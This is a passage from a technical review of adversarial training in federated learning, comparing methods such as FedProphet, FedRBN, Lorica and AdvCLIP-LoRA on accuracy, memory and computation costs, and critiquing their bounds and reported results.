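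In one test of FADE on CIFAR-10, 20% of clients trained all of VGG-11 and the others each trained one of its two modules. The shared model reached 65.42% clean and 32.22% robust accuracy, compared with 64.73% and 33.27% when every client trained the whole network. With four modules, accuracy fell to 63.19% clean and 29.33% robust. FADE cut memory by more than 40% with two modules and more than 70% with four, and it cut computation by 50 to 75%. The memory figures include only the parameters a client loads, not activations, which take up much of the memory in networks this small.

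#### FedProphet step by step

FADE trains all modules during the same period, so a module's input features keep changing as other clients update the modules before it. FedProphet finishes one module before it starts the next:

1. The server divides the network. It adds layers (or residual blocks, in a ResNet) to a module until the next one would exceed the memory of the weakest client. VGG16 and ResNet34 each ended up as seven modules.
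2. Clients train the first module with its early exit, using PGD-10 on the images with a budget of 8/255. The server averages the results after each round.
3. When accuracy stops improving, or after 500 rounds, the server freezes the module.
4. Clients run their images through the frozen part and train the next module on the resulting features. PGD now perturbs these features instead of the pixels.
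5. This continues until the last module, whose output is that of the whole network.

For the complete network to be robust, each module has to withstand whatever shift an attacker can cause in the features it receives. This requires a limit on how far a perturbation grows inside the previous module. Write z for a module's output features, W and b for the weights of its exit, and CE for the cross-entropy. The client trains on the loss

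$$\mathrm{CE}(W^{T}z + b,\; y) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|z\|^2 .$$

The second term makes the loss strongly convex in z, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. If an attack shifts the features by Δz, the loss must then rise by at least

$$-g\,\|\Delta z\| + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\Delta z\|^2 ,$$

where g is the length of the loss gradient at z. If adversarial training has also ensured that no attack raises the loss by more than c, the shift cannot be arbitrarily large, and solving for it gives

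$$\|\Delta z\| \le \frac{g}{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\mu} + \frac{g^2}{\mu^2}} .$$

With g = 0.1, c = 0.5 and μ = 1, the shift is at most 1.1. But Tang and colleagues used μ = 0.00001 in their main experiments, which raises the limit to about 20,000 for the same g and c, too loose to guarantee anything. Values of μ up to 0.00001 improved robustness only slightly, and values of 0.0001 and above interfered with training and could make it diverge.

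Tang and colleagues say the effect is small because the exit's loss is already strongly convex around most inputs. But the loss cannot be strongly convex in every direction. With ten classes and 512 features, the exit computes only ten numbers, so the features can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing its prediction. Their own justification for the extra term makes the same point. The formal bound therefore explains little of FedProphet's measured robustness.

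#### Adjusting the budget and using stronger clients

When a module is finished, clients measure how far attacks shift its output, and the server sets the feature budget to the average shift multiplied by a factor that starts at about 0.3. The server then compares the current module's ratio of clean to robust accuracy with the ratio at the end of the previous module. It raises the factor by 0.1 if the current ratio is more than 5% higher, and lowers it by 0.1 if the ratio is more than 5% lower. For example, if the previous module ended with 70% clean and 50% robust accuracy (a ratio of 1.4) and the current module has 72% and 46% (a ratio of 1.57), the server raises the factor.

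The server also gives clients with spare capacity additional modules to train together with the current one. All the modules a client trains must fit in its memory and take no longer to train than the slowest client needs for one module. These clients compute their loss at the exit of their last module, so it is closer to the loss of the complete network. This reduces a basic problem of module-wise training, that features suited to an early exit may not suit later layers.

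The table shows what each part contributes. Robust accuracy is under PGD with 20 steps.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network at once | 79.74% | 56.76% | 46.56% | 19.76% |
| FedProphet | 77.79% | 59.22% | 45.04% | 19.74% |
| FedProphet without budget adjustment | 79.04% | 56.98% | 59.99% | 10.80% |
| FedProphet without extra modules | 71.66% | 57.18% | 14.67% | 7.93% |
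| FedRolex | 67.14% | 54.13% | 30.18% | 11.78% |

FedProphet nearly matched the results of training the whole network at once while using about 80% less memory, with 60 MB instead of 302 MB for VGG16 and 224 MB instead of 1,130 MB for ResNet34. On the larger Caltech-256 photographs, however, it depended on stronger clients training extra modules, without which clean accuracy fell by two thirds. When weak devices were more common, robust accuracy on these photographs was 14.93%, almost 5 points lower than when training the whole network.

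FedProphet's claimed speed-up of up to 10.8 times comes from a simulation on Caltech-256, where it took about 10 hours and training the whole network took about 108, mostly because of memory swapping. On CIFAR-10 the speed-up was 2.4 times, or 1.9 times when more of the devices were weak. A hospital whose GPUs can hold the entire model does not need to swap, so it should not expect a similar gain.

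### Passing robustness from strong clients to weak ones

The FADE experiments showed that when only 20% of clients train adversarially, plain averaging loses much of their robustness. Hong and colleagues tried to preserve it using batch normalisation, a layer common in convolutional networks. The layer subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation, using statistics collected during training. Attacked images produce different statistics from unaltered ones, even when they look the same.

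Their method, FedRBN, therefore keeps two sets of statistics, one for unaltered images and one for attacked images. Clients that train adversarially collect both. The other clients have no attacked images, so the server estimates the missing set for each of them by averaging the sets from the adversarially trained clients. It gives more weight to clients whose statistics for unaltered images are similar to the recipient's. A client with a similarity of 0.95 gets about 150 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.90.

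The weaker clients then train on each unaltered image twice, once with each set of statistics, keeping the borrowed set fixed so that the remaining weights adapt to it. This takes twice the computation of an ordinary training step but requires no attack.

Hong and colleagues tested this on the digits and on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches, paintings and other pictures divided among 30 clients. The attack had seven steps and a budget of 8/255. Computation is measured in trillions of additions and multiplications per pass over the data.

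| Method | Clients training adversarially | Digits, clean | Digits, robust | Digits, computation | DomainNet, clean | DomainNet, robust | DomainNet, computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | All | 86.1% | 58.3% | 7.4 | 47.4% | 24.6% | 127.9 |
| FedAvg | 20% | 84.6% | 42.6% | 2.2 | 57.8% | 15.4% | 38.4 |
| FedRBN | All | 84.9% | 62.0% | 7.4 | 61.6% | 35.7% | 127.9 |
| FedRBN | 20% | 87.3% | 55.8% | 2.9 | 62.5% | 28.1% | 51.2 |

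When 20% of clients trained adversarially, FedRBN recovered most of the robustness with about 40% of the computation. On DomainNet, it even beat FedAvg with adversarial training on all clients. FedRBN also kept its lead on the digits under AutoAttack, where it scored 48.3% against FedAvg's 32.9%.

Tang and colleagues got much worse results when they retested FedRBN for the FedProphet comparison. On CIFAR-10, it had 39.82% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 55.01% when all clients did adversarial training. On Caltech-256, it correctly classified 78.38% of unaltered photographs and 0% of those attacked with AutoAttack. They attribute the results to the small number of clients that had the resources for adversarial training. Their clients also differed in the classes they held, whereas FedRBN's similarity weights are designed for clients whose pictures differ in style, as Hong and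 colleagues' did.

A standard transformer has no stored statistics for FedRBN to pass on, because its layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation afresh for every token. A federation could still have only its strong members train a transformer adversarially, but it would need another way to transfer the robustness to the rest.

### What module-wise training would need on a pre-trained transformer

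FADE, FedProphet and FedRBN were tested on networks far smaller than today's foundation models. ResNet34 has 21 million parameters. ViT-B has four times as many, and a 7-billion-parameter language model has more than 300 times as many. Tang and colleagues mention transformers only as future work.

Memory would be the easier part. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, which could serve as modules. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 32 blocks of about 200 million parameters each. At 16 bytes per parameter, training one block takes 3.2 GB, plus activations, instead of 112 GB for the whole model. That would fit on a laptop but not on a phone with 1.6 GB free. The client also doesn't need to keep the earlier, frozen blocks in memory, because it can run each text through them once and store the features, which take about 4 MB for a text of 500 tokens.

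The early exits are a bigger obstacle. FedProphet trains its networks from scratch, so each module can adapt to the features the previous one produces. In a pre-trained model, the later blocks are already fitted to particular features. If clients train the first block to predict classes through an exit, it may discard information that the other blocks rely on, and the benefit of pre-training could disappear block by block. For a language model, the exit would also be large. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 features, it would have 131 million parameters, well over half as many as the block itself.

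One alternative is to drop the exit and train each block on perturbed features to match the original block's output on unperturbed ones. Tang and colleagues rejected a similar objective because it needed extra memory, but the client can avoid this by saving the original outputs in advance. This training would directly limit how much perturbations grow, without requiring strong convexity. Small errors might still add up over 32 blocks, which would have to be tested experimentally.

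The number of rounds could cancel out the savings in communication. A block takes up about 0.4 GB at 16 bits, so a client that trained each of the 32 blocks for 500 rounds would upload about 6.5 TB, compared with 7 TB for training the whole model for 500 rounds. Module-wise training would save much traffic only if pre-trained blocks needed far fewer rounds than FedProphet's limit. The federation would also need members able to train several blocks together, because FedProphet did badly on Caltech-256 without them.

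## Adversarial training of low-rank adapters

A client that trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the pre-trained weights W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A. It needs no gradients or optimiser state for W and never sends W to the server, which saves most of the upload and much of the memory. Adapters save much less of PGD's computation, because every attack step still runs through the whole network.

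### Computation with a frozen backbone

A full training step costs 3F: one forward pass, one set of gradients for the layers' inputs and one for their weights. Freezing the backbone removes the last of these, apart from the gradients for the adapters themselves, which are small enough to ignore. The input gradients remain necessary, because the loss gradient can reach an adapter in an early layer only by passing back through all the later ones. An ordinary adapter step therefore costs about 2F. So does a PGD step, which has to carry the gradient all the way back to the pixels or embeddings. With K attack steps, the total is

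$$2KF + 2F = 2(K+1)F .$$

Adversarial training of low-rank adapters saves more computation relative to full adversarial training when the software for full training computes weight gradients during the attack and then discards them.

| Attack steps (K) | Frozen backbone | Full training, no weight gradients in the attack | Saving | Full training, weight gradients in the attack | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
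| 0 | 2F | 3F | 33% | 3F | 33% |
| 1 | 4F | 5F | 20% | 6F | 33% |
| 3 | 8F | 9F | 11% | 12F | 33% |
| 10 | 22F | 23F | 4% | 33F | 33% |

A programmer can get nearly all of the constant one-third saving in computing time without adapters, by switching off the unnecessary gradients. With those gradients off, in the earlier example of a laptop that trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 texts, LoRA would shorten the adversarial pass only from 81 minutes to 78. An ordinary LoRA pass over the same texts would take 7 minutes, so the attack multiplies the client's computing time by 11.

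Putting adapters only in the last layers doesn't save much compute either. If they are in the last quarter of the network, ordinary training can stop the backward pass there and takes about 1.25F. Each attack step still needs a backward pass all the way to the input, so ten steps bring the total to about 21.25F.

Training a low-rank adapter requires much less memory and a much smaller upload than full training. The frozen weights of the 7-billion-parameter model occupy 14 GB at 16 bits, and an adapter with 20 million parameters adds 0.3 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The total is 14.3 GB, compared with 112 GB for full training. The upload shrinks from 14 GB to 40 MB. A 16 GB graphics card could just hold the model and adapter, with less than 2 GB left for activations.

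### TRADES and the measured costs

Qi, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Sylva*, measured these costs with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019. TRADES starts from the fact that a model can fail on an attacked image in two ways. Either it already gets the unaltered image wrong, or the attack pushes a correctly classified image across a decision boundary. The loss has one term for each:

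$$\mathrm{CE}\left(f(x),\, y\right) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\, \|\, f(x+\delta)\right).$$

The attacker looks for the change δ that moves the model's prediction furthest from its prediction for the unaltered image, regardless of the label. Suppose a two-class model gives a cat picture a probability of 0.9 for "cat", and the attack lowers it to 0.6. The cross-entropy on the unaltered picture is 0.11, and the KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.23. With the KL term weighted by β = 6, the loss is 0.11 + 1.36 = 1.47, so almost all of it comes from the difference between the two predictions. A lower β favours accuracy on unaltered images. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at δ = 0 the two predictions are identical and the gradient of the KL term is zero.

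The measurements used CIFAR-10 on a single client, with a ResNet18 and three pre-trained vision transformers of increasing size. Times are in seconds per pass over the data.

| Model | Training | Trained parameters | Time | Memory | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Full | 11.16 million | 380 | 1.25 GB | 62.05% | 54.36% |
| ResNet18 | LoRA | 0.51 million | 310 | 0.98 GB | 59.35% | 48.22% |
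| ViT-T | Full | 7.37 million | 1,130 | 1.04 GB | 60.14% | 53.28% |
| ViT-T | LoRA | 1.95 million | 840 | 0.89 GB | 63.27% | 58.72% |
| ViT-B | Full | 84.84 million | 1,900 | 4.86 GB | 64.37% | 59.02% |
| ViT-B | LoRA | 2.06 million | 1,600 | 3.14 GB | 69.73% | 61.14% |
| ViT-L | Full | 292.14 million | 6,380 | 11.43 GB | 70.66% | 62.18% |
| ViT-L | LoRA | 2.29 million | 4,900 | 6.63 GB | 75.91% | 64.69% |

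LoRA reduced the measured training time by 16% to 26%. With ten attack steps, full TRADES training takes 27F of compute and LoRA takes 25F, a saving of 7%. If full training also computes weight gradients during the attack, which it doesn't need, it takes 37F and LoRA saves 32%. Computing some of these unneeded gradients would explain why the measured savings fall between 7% and 32%, and so would the time full training spends moving weights and optimiser data around in memory.

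On ViT-L, LoRA saved 4.8 GB of memory. About 4 GB of that comes from not storing gradients and optimiser data for 290 million parameters, at 14 bytes per parameter. Most of the 6.63 GB still in use must be activations, because the frozen weights take up only 0.6 GB at 16 bits or 1.2 GB at 32 bits.

#### LoRA-FA

The extended version of the method, Lorica, replaces LoRA with LoRA-FA ("frozen A"). An adapter first multiplies the layer's input by A, which might reduce 4,096 numbers to 8, and then by B, which expands them again. LoRA-FA leaves A at its random starting values and trains only B, which halves the number of trained parameters. It also reduces the memory needed for activations. To compute the gradient for A, a client has to store the layer's full input of 4,096 numbers per token, but the gradient for B requires only the 8 numbers A produces.

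On ViT-L, LoRA-FA trained 1.15 million parameters, took 4,390 seconds per pass, and reached 62.98% robust accuracy, 1.7 points below LoRA and 0.8 points above full training. On ResNet18, its robust accuracy was 46.73%, almost 8 points below full training.

The memory figures for LoRA-FA are harder to believe. For all four models they are half of LoRA's, for example 3.32 GB instead of 6.63 GB on ViT-L. Freezing A halves the trained parameters, but it doesn't shrink the frozen backbone and leaves many activations in place, such as those of the attention layers, so figures of exactly half in every case were probably not measured. In a later comparison, Qi and colleagues give 5.37 GB for Lorica on ViT-L, a more plausible reduction of 19% from LoRA.

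### Averaging two matrices

LoRA-FA also removes an error that ordinary LoRA causes in federated learning. What a client adds to the model is the product BA, so the server should average the products. If it averages B and A separately, as plain FedAvg does, it gets a different result. With p<sub>k</sub> for the weight of client k and bars for weighted averages, the difference is

$$\sum_k p_k B_k A_k - \bar{B}\bar{A} = \sum_k p_k \,(B_k - \bar{B})(A_k - \bar{A}) .$$

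Averaging the factors B and A separately can give a different result from averaging their products. In a simple example, the matrices are single numbers and two equally weighted clients have B = 2, A = 3 and B = 4, A = 1. Their products are 6 and 4, which average to 5, but the factors average to 3 and 2, whose product is 6. In the worst case, averaging the factors erases a change that both clients learned. If one client has B = 1 and A = 1 and the other has B = −1 and A = −1, both products are 1, but the factors each average to 0, so their product is 0.

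Clients are unlikely to end up that far apart, because they all start the round from the same B and A. The error is a product of two deviations, so it is tiny while both are small but quadruples if both double. Zhu and colleagues found that training against stronger attacks pushes clients' models further apart, so this error should be larger in adversarial than in ordinary training, and larger still with non-IID data or many local passes.

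The server can avoid the error by stacking the clients' matrices side by side, which reproduces the average product exactly. But this turns 15 adapters of rank 4 into one of rank up to 60, and every client has to download 15 times as much. Compressing the result back to rank 4 discards part of what the clients learned. LoRA-FA avoids the error if all clients have the same A, because the deviations A<sub>k</sub> − Ā are then zero and averaging B is the same as averaging the products.

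Fixing A also makes the distance between two clients' adapters more meaningful, and Lorica's server uses this distance to weight them. Under ordinary LoRA, two clients' adapters can have very different factors even when the products of those factors are identical.

### How Lorica trains

Lorica has two phases. In the first, clients share their adapters but keep their classifiers, the final layers that turn features into class scores, to themselves. A round goes like this:

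1. Each client downloads the shared adapters, adds them to the frozen backbone and attaches its own classifier.
2. It attacks its images with PGD and trains the adapters and the classifier on the results, for five passes over its data.
3. It sends the adapters to the server.
4. The server groups the clients by similarity and sends back a weighted average of all adapters, along with an average for the client's own group.

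The idea behind keeping classifiers local is that robust features are useful to every client, but the right decision boundaries depend on each client's mix of classes.

#### The local loss

Clients minimise the sum

$$h_y\, \mathrm{CE}\left(f(x+\delta), y\right) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\right) + \lambda_2\, \|w - w_{\text{ref}}\|^2 .$$

The first two terms resemble TRADES, except that the cross-entropy applies to the attacked image. The third ties the client's adapters w to a mixture of the global and the group average. For a class with n examples on the client, the weight h is proportional to

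$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{\,n}} .$$

The weighting is supposed to help rare classes. With γ = 0.9, a class with one example gets a weight of 1, one with 10 examples gets 0.154, one with 50 gets 0.101 and one with 500 gets 0.100, so all classes with more than about 50 examples count almost the same. If 15 clients share the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each has an average of about 333 per class. The experiments drew the class mixes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 10, which makes the numbers vary by about 30% around that average, so nearly every class is far too large for the weights to make a difference.

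Lowering γ to 0.3 should have changed nothing on CIFAR-10, since the client rescales the weights to add up to one. But in the tests of Sylva, which has the same setting, robust accuracy fell from 55.03% to 52.97%. Differences of about two points between single runs may be due to chance.

#### Weighting clients and filtering out malicious ones

To average the adapters, the server writes each client's parameters as one long vector and finds its five nearest neighbours. It uses a ball tree, a data structure that sorts points into nested spheres so that the server doesn't have to compare every pair of clients. A client's weight is proportional to

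$$\sum_{m=1}^{5} \exp\left(-\frac{d_m}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where d<sub>m</sub> is the distance to its m-th neighbour and σ a constant. With σ = 1, a client whose neighbours are all at distance 1 gets 7.4 times the weight of one whose neighbours are at distance 3.

Sylva assumed that all clients are honest. For Lorica, Qi and colleagues first studied how a malicious client affects the adapters. They ran 15 clients with non-IID data, including one client that trained on false labels, and compressed the adapters to three dimensions. The malicious client's adapter had drifted away from the majority, but so had the adapters of some honest clients with unusual data, and these overlapped with the malicious one. This is direct evidence for the dilemma that robust averaging rules face in adversarial training. Averaging only the adapters close to each other still gave better accuracy and robustness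 than averaging all of them.

Lorica looks for outliers within each group of similar clients instead of across the federation. The server takes the median of the group's adapters, parameter by parameter, measures each client's distance from it, and excludes clients whose distance is much larger than is typical for the group. Suppose the distances are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0. The median distance is 1.2, and the median deviation from it is 0.1. If the server allows three such deviations above the median, the limit is 1.5, and the server excludes the client at 4.0. Honest clients with unusual data are less likely to be excluded under this rule if there are several of them, because they form their own group.

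Malicious clients can do the same. If six of them send identical adapters, each adapter has five neighbours at distance 0 and gets the highest possible weight in the formula. None of them is an outlier within their group. Qi and colleagues report that Lorica withstood malicious clients better than Sylva did, including versions of Sylva with a median or a trimmed mean, but they show these results only as charts. Clients coordinating this way would be a harder test than one client with false labels.

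#### Recovering clean accuracy

In the second phase, each client merges the adapters into its backbone and retrains a few layers on unaltered images to regain some clean accuracy. The choice of layers matters because some can change without much loss of robustness. Qi and colleagues retrained different combinations and found that the layers that looked safest individually were not always the best together, so testing layers one at a time is an unreliable way to choose them.

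Sylva chooses which layers to retrain by their Shapley value, a concept from game theory. It adds layers to the retrained set in random order, records how much each one improves the result, and averages over many orders. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.24% with 50 sampled orders to 55.03% with 300, so the client has to run many trials.

Lorica instead learns which layers to train. Each layer gets a gate z between 0 and 1 and uses the weights W + zΔW, where ΔW is the change from retraining. The client alternates between training for a few steps with the gates fixed and updating the gates, which should favour layers that improve clean accuracy without much loss of robustness. As printed, the objective would reward a higher loss on attacked images, presumably because of a sign error. The client then resets the model and trains only the 10% of layers with the largest gate values.

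This phase involves no communication, but it may use more memory than the adapters did. If ΔW covers a layer's full weights, as the formula suggests, the client must store changes and gradients for the entire backbone while it is still choosing.

### Results for Lorica

The main experiments used 15 clients. Each model was tested against four attacks: FGSM, PGD, SparseFool (which changes only a few pixels) and PAP (the grey-box attack through the public backbone). The table gives the results for ViT-L, with robust accuracy measured under PGD. STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

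| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | STL-10, clean | STL-10, robust | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with PGD training | 40.50% | 43.89% | 35.89% | 39.88% | 61.69% | 70.69% | 14.35% | 26.04% |
| FedAvg with TRADES | 52.37% | 44.47% | 43.70% | 38.11% | 75.24% | 70.40% | 24.73% | 24.93% |
| DBFAT | 54.92% | 46.13% | 46.79% | 39.91% | 80.96% | 70.88% | 25.66% | 26.91% |
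| Per-LoRA | 55.83% | 47.60% | 46.95% | 41.20% | 78.83% | 70.25% | 25.97% | 26.32% |
| Sylva | 61.51% | 56.39% | 50.51% | 43.52% | 82.51% | 74.20% | 29.62% | 28.87% |
| Lorica | 62.48% | 56.89% | 52.14% | 45.10% | 83.02% | 75.25% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

Per-LoRA also gives each client its own model. It uses the adapters to compute how much each client should rely on the others, and here it used the TRADES loss for training.

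Lorica had the highest clean and robust accuracy on all four data sets. Its lead over Sylva is between 0.5 and 1.6 points, which could be chance, and it changed the adapters, the averaging and the layer selection together, so the lead can't be attributed to LoRA-FA. Its lead over older methods is much larger on CIFAR-10 than on the other data sets. The headline gains of 55.0% in clean and 35.3% in robust accuracy are relative gains for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 over FedAvg with PGD training, the weakest baseline on both measures. In the same test, Lorica beat FedProx combined with Gen-AF, a method for adversarially fine-tuning pre-trained models, by 6.1 points in clean accuracy and 11.3 points in robust accuracy.

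The attacks were evidently too weak to find the worst case. FedAvg with PGD training scored higher under attack than without an attack on every data set, by almost 12 points on CIFAR-100. None of the four attacks is as strong as AutoAttack. The comparison does not list a perturbation budget with the scores, so they cannot be compared directly with work at 8/255.

Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack's budget at test time, and the scores here are low for pre-trained transformers. Tang and colleagues trained a VGG16 network from scratch that reached 79.74% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 17 points more than Lorica with ViT-L. The training budgets and data splits may differ, but pre-training should have given Lorica an advantage.

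Each client's test images also had the same mix of classes as its training images, which favors local classifiers. If a client has no tiger images, its classifier can learn never to predict "tiger". This protects it from attacks that try to produce that label, and it loses no accuracy because its test set has no tigers either. It would be a problem for a hospital that later sees a new disease, because its classifier could have learned never to predict that disease.

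#### Upload time and computing time

Lorica's claimed reduction in communication of up to 68 times is relative to uploading all of ViT-L after TRADES training, which took 47.6 seconds, compared with 0.7 for Lorica. Another adapter method would also save most of that time. In the Sylva tests, Per-LoRA needed about 3 seconds for ViT-L and Sylva about 1. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier, which only Per-LoRA uploads. But a single-layer classifier for ten classes has about 10,000 parameters on ViT-L, compared with 2.29 million in the adapters, so uploading it can hardly triple the time.

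For these clients, computing takes far longer than communication. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer that carmakers build into vehicles, one pass over the data with ViT-L took 2,410 seconds with full training and 1,700 with Sylva. Fifty rounds of five passes would take 7.0 days with full training and 4.9 days with Sylva, while the fifty uploads would take 40 minutes and about one minute. Sylva's advertised 50-fold reduction in communication therefore saves 39 minutes, and its 29% reduction in computing time saves two days. Communication would matter more on a slow mobile connection or with a much larger model.

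Taking fewer attack steps would save more than either. The results below show how Sylva with ViT-B performed on CIFAR-10 as the strength of PGD in training, apparently the number of steps, varied. The computation is calculated as 2(K+1)F, which leaves out the extra passes for the KL term.

| Attack steps | Computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8F | 61.26% | 48.04% |
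| 5 | 12F | 60.64% | 52.16% |
| 10 | 22F | 59.03% | 55.03% |
| 15 | 32F | 56.89% | 56.96% |

Using five steps instead of ten reduces a client's computation by 45% and robust accuracy by 2.9 points. On the other three data sets, Lorica loses only 0.9 to 1.8 points even with three steps.

### Adapters for vision-language models

Two other methods adversarially train adapters for models that combine images and text. Both are centralised, so they show what a single client could do with its own data.

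#### AdvLoRA

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with BLIP, a model that can find the right caption for an image or image for a caption, in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation*. Their test data included captioned photographs from Flickr30K (about 32,000 images) and MSCOCO (about 123,000). The attacker alters the image so that its embedding no longer matches the correct text. After ordinary fine-tuning with various methods, attacks on MSCOCO and on a set of videos reduced performance by about 31% on average.

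Adversarial training with plain LoRA did not make BLIP robust enough, according to Ji and colleagues. Their method, AdvLoRA, keeps the adapter's form but derives the starting values of both matrices from the pre-trained weights:

1. It treats the columns of W as points and sorts them into as many clusters as the adapter has ranks.
2. The cluster centres become one of the adapter's matrices, and the distances from each column to each centre become the other.
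3. It adjusts both matrices until their product is as close as possible to W.
4. It trains the adapter on attacked images, multiplied by a factor α that is itself trainable.

The second step is odd because the product initially gives the most weight to the centres that least resemble each column, since their distances are largest. The third step has to correct this. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix decomposition, would give the closest low-rank product directly.

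Starting near W also changes the model's behavior before training begins, which standard LoRA avoids. In AdvLoRA, each layer computes W plus α times an approximation of W, so the adapter strengthens the layer's main directions unless α starts near zero. In a federation, the server would have to compute the starting matrices once and send them to every client. Otherwise, clients could get differently ordered clusters, and averaging their matrices would mix unrelated directions.

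#### Few-shot training with CLIP

Clients in a federation may have only a handful of labelled images per class. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) tests adversarial training with that little data. Its method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, adds adapters to all weight matrices in both of CLIP's encoders and alternates between attack steps on the images and adapter updates.

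The proof that the procedure converges assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning that each image has a single worst perturbation and the loss falls off steadily around it. This is not generally true of neural networks. As written, the algorithm also uses one perturbation for a whole batch and carries it over to the next, which would make the attack weaker than computing a separate perturbation for each image.

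The table shows results on ImageNet with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, averaged over three runs. The computation is per update, again from the formula.

| Attack steps | Computation | 1 image per class, clean | PGD | 4 images per class, clean | PGD | 16 images per class, clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LoRA) | 2F | 70.24% | 4.73% | 71.52% | 5.12% | 73.41% | 5.51% |
| 1 | 4F | 56.02% | 17.10% | 67.81% | 37.74% | 72.03% | 30.24% |
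| 2 | 6F | 54.76% | 19.44% | 67.63% | 38.42% | 71.96% | 48.73% |
| 10 | 22F | 42.88% | 22.38% | 65.93% | 45.07% | 67.00% | 57.56% |

With 16 images per class, two attack steps gave most of the robustness of ten steps with about a quarter of the computation, and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. With one image per class, ten steps raised robustness by 18 points but lowered clean accuracy by 27. A client with so little data would do better to use few attack steps or rely on other clients for robustness.

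The PGD scores are probably too high. In the 16-image test with ten steps, the model scored 57.56% under PGD but 54.71% under the one-step FGSM attack. On a data set of pet photographs with four images per class, the scores were 82.02% and 71.70%. With the same perturbation budget, PGD should lower the score at least as much as FGSM does. Either PGD had a smaller budget or it failed to find the worst-case perturbation.

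### Does low rank limit robustness?

There is a mathematical reason to expect a limit. A layer's singular values are the factors by which it stretches changes in different directions, and a robust network should not stretch small changes much. Adding a matrix of rank r can suppress at most r of these directions. In particular, the largest stretch that remains satisfies

$$\|W + BA\| \;\ge\; \sigma_{r+1}(W),$$

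where σ<sub>r+1</sub> is the (r + 1)-th largest singular value of W. If a layer stretches changes in 100 directions by a factor of 5 or more, then after adding an adapter of rank 8 it still does so in at least 92.

This limits each layer but not necessarily the whole network. ViT-L has 24 blocks, and an adapter in a later block can remove the model's sensitivity to directions that an earlier block still amplifies. Attacks may also depend on only a few directions. Ji and colleagues cite as motivation a theory of shallow convolutional networks in which low-rank changes are well suited to improving robustness.

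In the Sylva and Lorica experiments, rank made little difference. Reducing it from 4 to 1 lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on GTSRB, 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on STL-10, and raising it from 4 to 8 brought no consistent gain. However, clients also trained a full classifier and, in the second phase, a few complete layers, so not all changes to the models were low-rank. The second phase used unaltered images, so it should not have added robustness.

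LoRA had higher robust accuracy than full training on all three transformers. Full training can represent every solution that LoRA can, so it must have found worse ones. It may have overfitted or needed a lower learning rate, in which case a better-tuned baseline could overtake LoRA.

ResNet18, by contrast, lost 6 points with LoRA. Its convolutional layers or weaker pre-trained features may matter more than the number of trainable parameters, because LoRA trained 4.6% as many parameters as full training did in ResNet18 and only 0.8% as many in ViT-L. The ranks may also have differed between models. ViT-L has twice as many blocks as ViT-T, and each is more than five times as wide, so at equal rank its adapters should be about ten times as large, but the reported sizes are 2.29 million parameters for ViT-L and 1.95 million for ViT-T.

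The problems with plain LoRA on BLIP don't show that low rank alone limits robustness. AdvLoRA has the same low-rank form, so if it is more robust, the difference comes from its starting point and the factor α.

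## Adversarial training of prompts

With prompt tuning, a client trains even fewer parameters than with low-rank adapters. Both of CLIP's encoders stay frozen, and the client trains only a few vectors that are fed into them alongside the class names or the image patches. How well these vectors protect against adversarial examples depends on which encoder receives them and how robust that encoder already was.

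### Attacking the image and updating the prompt

Write I(x) for CLIP's embedding of image x, and T(P, c) for its embedding of class name c together with the learned vectors P. The logit of class c is the cosine similarity of the two, divided by a temperature τ of about 0.01. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FedAPT*, divide each training step into two problems. PGD first looks for the change to the image that raises the loss most under the current prompt:

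$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(\cos\left(I(x+\delta),\, T(P,\cdot)\right)/\tau,\; y\right).$$

The client then keeps the attacked image fixed and updates the prompt vectors alone, with learning rate η:

$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\, \nabla_P L\left(\cos\left(I(x+\delta^*),\, T(P,\cdot)\right)/\tau,\; y\right).$$

Small shifts in similarity matter because τ is small. If a picture has a similarity of 0.26 with "cat" and 0.24 with "dog", dividing by τ = 0.01 gives logits of 26 and 24, and the odds for "cat" are about 7 to 1. An attack that swaps the two similarities reverses the odds.

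A prompt on the text side cannot stop the attacker from shifting the image embedding. For embeddings of length 1, the lead of the correct class y over a wrong class c is proportional to

$$I(x) \cdot \left(T(P,y) - T(P,c)\right).$$

If the attack shifts the image embedding by Δ, the lead of class y over class c changes in proportion to Δ · (T(P, y) − T(P, c)). Training the text prompt changes only the second factor. It can turn the difference between the two class embeddings towards directions in which the image embedding is hard to shift, but no text prompt will help if the attacker can shift the embedding far in every direction. Visual prompts go into the image encoder, so they can also change Δ.

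### AdvPT, APT and FAP

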